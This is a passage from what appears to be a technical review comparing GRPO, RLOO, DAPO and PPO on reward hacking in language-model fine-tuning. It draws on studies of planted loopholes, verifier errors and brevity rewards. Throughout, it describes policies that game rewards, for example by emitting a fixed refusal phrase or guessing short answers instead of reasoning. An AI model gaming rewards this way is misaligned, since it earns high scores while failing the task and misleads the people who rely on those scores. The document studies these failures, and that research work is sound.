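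DAPO's results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because DAPO divides by the standard deviation too, yet its smallest model hacked about as often as RLOO's. The paper attributes DAPO's improvement at larger sizes to decoupled clipping, which sets a higher upper limit on probability ratios than GRPO does. But its appendix lists a single clipping range of 0.2 and a loss setting named "dapo". In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, that setting selects only DAPO's averaging over tokens, and the higher clipping limit is a separate option. The study's DAPO may therefore have been GRPO with a different averaging rule, although the study used a different library, where the setting could work differently.

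The 2-billion-parameter model hacked more under DAPO than under GRPO, even though DAPO's averaging rule should have slowed the exploit. If the phrase has 10 tokens and the seven other responses have 80 each, GRPO raises the probability of each token in the phrase 56 times as strongly as it lowers the probability of each token in the others. Under DAPO, the factor is 7. Chance differences between runs may partly explain the result.

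Another possible reason GRPO's policies hacked less is that the KL penalty held them closer to the starting model. The study used a coefficient of 0.04 for both algorithms, but RLOO subtracted the penalty from the reward. GRPO adds it to the loss after normalizing the reward, as ModelScope's documentation for the study's library shows. Dividing the reward by a standard deviation of 2 or 3 while leaving the penalty unchanged makes the penalty two or three times as strong relative to the reward.

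### Less hacking or slower learning

Under this reward, a policy can earn the maximum only by writing the phrase in response to every question, so learning the task is the same as hacking it. A low hacking rate therefore means the policy hasn't learned the task very well. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO's reward rose fastest, followed by DAPO's and then GRPO's. RLOO and DAPO also had higher hacking rates than GRPO.

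With enough training, GRPO should reach the same result. For a fixed reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy takes the reference model's odds of one response $y_1$ against another response $y_2$ and multiplies them by

$$\exp\left(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The phrase earns 6 points more than a short ordinary answer, so at $\beta = 0.04$ its odds relative to that answer rise by a factor of $e^{150}$. A penalty three times as strong would still leave a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The penalty can slow the policy's shift to the phrase, but it is far too weak to prevent it.

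Each algorithm trained on only 8,000 responses, from two passes through 500 questions with eight responses per question. RLOO may already have finished learning the exploit by the end of training. Under the judge's instructions, a correct refusal of a risky question isn't hacking, so a policy that always wrote the phrase would have a hacking rate well below 100% if many test questions were risky. RLOO's rate was nearly the same at all three sizes, as expected if its policies had reached that ceiling.

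All three algorithms used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, without separate tuning. The paper doesn't report the optimizer or the number of random seeds. AdamW would have canceled a constant difference in scale, but RLOO's advantages range from 0.76 to 4.2 times GRPO's in the four groups above. RLOO gives extra weight to groups in which the phrase appears, which probably speeds up the exploit.

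The paper's explanation may therefore be partly right about speed, but its advice to avoid RLOO when a reward is exploitable doesn't follow, because a developer could instead slow RLOO down by lowering its learning rate.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) offers some evidence that RLOO and GRPO lead to the same behavior. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a task with a loophole, using RLOO in the main experiments and GRPO in a follow-up. Its detection score, which rises when a model needs less reasoning to get the reward, climbed sharply under both algorithms once the model began to exploit the loophole.

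Comparing policies at the same training reward instead of the same step is one way to separate how fast a method learns from how prone it is to reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reward was a better basis than KL distance for comparing PPO with best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses. But in the refusal test, policies with equal rewards would have nearly equal hacking rates almost by construction. A useful comparison needs a task where a policy can earn reward either by doing it properly or by cheating.

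### Equal reward, different amounts of hacking

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) built a task with an exploitable reward. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the verifier accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer for each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate constant. They measured hacking as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over the problems. This share was about 12.8% before reinforcement learning.

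The table shows the change in percentage points for the two extreme cases. "Exact gradient" is the average update that RLOO and Dr. GRPO approach with very large groups. The GRPO runs used groups of eight samples and divided the advantages by the standard deviation.

| Method | Learning rate | Final reward, shared by all 64 | Change in hacking, shared by all 64 | Change in hacking, different for each problem |
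|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.0003 | 0.997 | −5.1 | −10.3 |
| | 0.001 | 1.000 | +2.8 | −10.2 |
| | 0.003 | 1.000 | +60.0 | −9.8 |
| | 0.01 | 1.000 | +86.9 | +21.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | 0.996 | −3.2 | −10.2 |
| | 0.001 | 0.998 | +62.3 | −9.8 |
| | 0.003 | 1.000 | +86.9 | −7.7 |

When all problems share the wrong answer, GRPO causes far more hacking than the exact gradient at a learning rate of 0.001, but the exact gradient produces almost the same amount at 0.003. Most of the difference between the algorithms could therefore come from step size. Matching runs by final reward wouldn't reveal this, because all seven earned nearly full reward even though hacking fell by 5 points in one and rose by 87 in others. A fair comparison has to try several learning rates for each algorithm.

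Step size isn't the only influence on hacking in this experiment. At every learning rate in the table, a wrong answer shared by all the problems led to more hacking than separate wrong answers did. The cause is that one network answers all the problems, so an update on one problem also changes the answers to others. Suppose the policy's current pass rate is $V$ on every problem, and a fraction $u$ of the problems accept a given wrong answer. That answer gets an advantage of $1-V$ where the verifier accepts it and $-V$ where it doesn't. If the policy is equally likely to give it on every problem, and updates spread equally between problems, the average push is proportional to

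$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

A wrong answer that earns reward on 60% of problems becomes more likely when the pass rate is 40% and less likely once the pass rate reaches 80%. If it earns reward on only one of 64 problems, training on the other 63 lowers its probability almost from the start. Yao's refusal phrase earned full reward on every question, so $u$ was 1 and training on no question lowered the phrase's probability.

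To check this explanation, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the network. The amount of hacking then no longer depended on how many problems shared the wrong answer. The formula is only a rough guide, because other measured effects of shared weights were about as large. It doesn't require a group baseline. An accurate critic would predict the same $V$, so PPO at λ = 1 should have the same average push.

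The team also tested which verifier errors are most worth fixing. They started from a model that had learned both a wrong answer shared across problems and a separate wrong answer for each problem, then stopped the verifier from accepting one kind or the other. Both fixes removed the same number of verifier errors. At a learning rate of 0.001, true accuracy ended at 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after removing the separate ones. At 0.003, the gap grew to 38 points. The verifier's reward stayed above 0.97 in all these cases, despite the differences in true accuracy.

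### When the easier reward takes over

A policy can also neglect the intended task when every reward measures something useful. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics, giving one point for a correct answer and one for a response under 200 tokens. The models learned to skip the reasoning and guess. When asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, one model gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens.

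The table shows the share of problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts, and its average response length.

| Reward and method | Solved, 1.7B | Tokens, 1.7B | Solved, 4B | Tokens, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 479 | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only, GRPO | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| Equal weights, Dr. GRPO | 17.4% | 29 | 21.2% | 9 |
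| 90% correctness, 10% brevity, GRPO | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct, GRPO | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

With equal weights, a short guess always earns the brevity point, while a long solution earns a point only if it is correct. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward unless short correct solutions are common enough to change this. A better baseline can't fix the problem, which is why Dr. GRPO failed along with GRPO. When the second reward was given for any negative final answer, models trained with either method made nearly every answer negative and solved fewer than 5% of problems.

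The paper also calculated the average updates for a simplified policy that chooses between a behavior favoring correctness and an easier one favoring the second reward. Starting from a policy that preferred correctness, GRPO took 10,235 updates to give the easier behavior 99% of the probability, and Dr. GRPO took 22,445. GRPO was the slower method in Yao's refusal test, but here it exploited the reward faster. The size of the rewards can explain the reversal, because their standard deviation is at most 1 in this calculation, so GRPO's division by it tends to enlarge the advantages instead of shrinking them.

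GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also makes it harder to limit a secondary reward with a low weight. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and only one is short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, RLOO gives the short answer an advantage of 0.1, while GRPO gives it 2.65. GRPO would give it 2.65 at any positive weight, because the group has only two reward levels. The weight therefore has little effect on hard problems, where many groups contain no correct answer.

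In the simplified model, Dr. GRPO avoids the takeover if the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight is below the chance of solving the problem. The main language-model experiments tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so they don't show whether it would have avoided the takeover with the smaller weight.

The most reliable remedy was to reward brevity only when the answer was correct. A short correct answer got 1, a long correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. This kept most of the accuracy gained from training on correctness alone and shortened responses by 33% and 44%.

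### Reward design compared with the algorithm

Yao and colleagues also used GRPO to test less extreme rewards on questions about safety. Their outcome-only reward checked only whether the response refused. Refusing earned +3 on a risky question and −1.5 on a harmless one, and answering earned the opposite. In the training set, 234 of 649 questions were risky. Before small adjustments for length and repetition, a policy that always refused would average +0.12, and one that always answered −0.12. A policy that can't distinguish risky questions from harmless ones therefore does better by refusing them all.

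The answer-aware reward added at most 3 points for using words from a reference answer. The evidence-aware reward also gave points for naming things in the image and deducted points for words that appeared in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents.

| Model size | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
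| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Adding the reference answer lowered the hacking rate by about 17 points in the two smaller models and by 5 to 6 points in the larger ones. Replacing RLOO with GRPO in the refusal test lowered the rate by 14 to 20 points. The two changes lowered the rate by similar amounts in the smaller models, though the experiments used different training data and starting models.

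The answer-aware reward also improved average response quality. The average quality score rose during training at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points out of 10, although 26% to 42% of individual responses got worse. With the outcome-only reward, the average fell by 0.98 points at 2 billion parameters and 0.64 at 32 billion.

Adding checks didn't always reduce hacking. The evidence-aware reward increased it at every size, probably because a response could earn points by listing objects without using them to answer the question. In a separate test on charts, a language model judged whether responses matched the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

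### No matching test with a critic

A search found no study that tested PPO, GRPO and RLOO on the same planted loophole. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in 96 language-model runs, but they measured task performance, not reward hacking. The closest evidence comes from work with learned reward models, where Zhu and colleagues saw GRPO collapse before PPO, possibly because of the divisions in GRPO's formula rather than its lack of a critic.

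For Yao's refusal phrase, a critic would probably make little difference to the final result. At λ = 1, PPO's average update has the same direction as RLOO's, apart from clipping and differences in the loss, so PPO should also learn to write the phrase. At λ = 0.95, the final reward would have 63% of its λ = 1 weight at the first token of a 10-token phrase. A badly initialized critic could delay or speed up the exploit, but would have much less influence than in a long mathematical solution.

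Policies trained with a critic can also hack the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) trained four models with PPO against learned reward models. With Gemma 2 9B, the reward model's score kept rising from about step 1,500 to step 2,500 as the policy exploited it. The score then collapsed, and the policy's win rate fell to zero. Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed, while Gemma 2 2B declined gradually after about 10,000 steps. Qwen3 4B Base improved throughout. Reshaping the reward kept PPO stable on both models that had collapsed, with the critic still in place.
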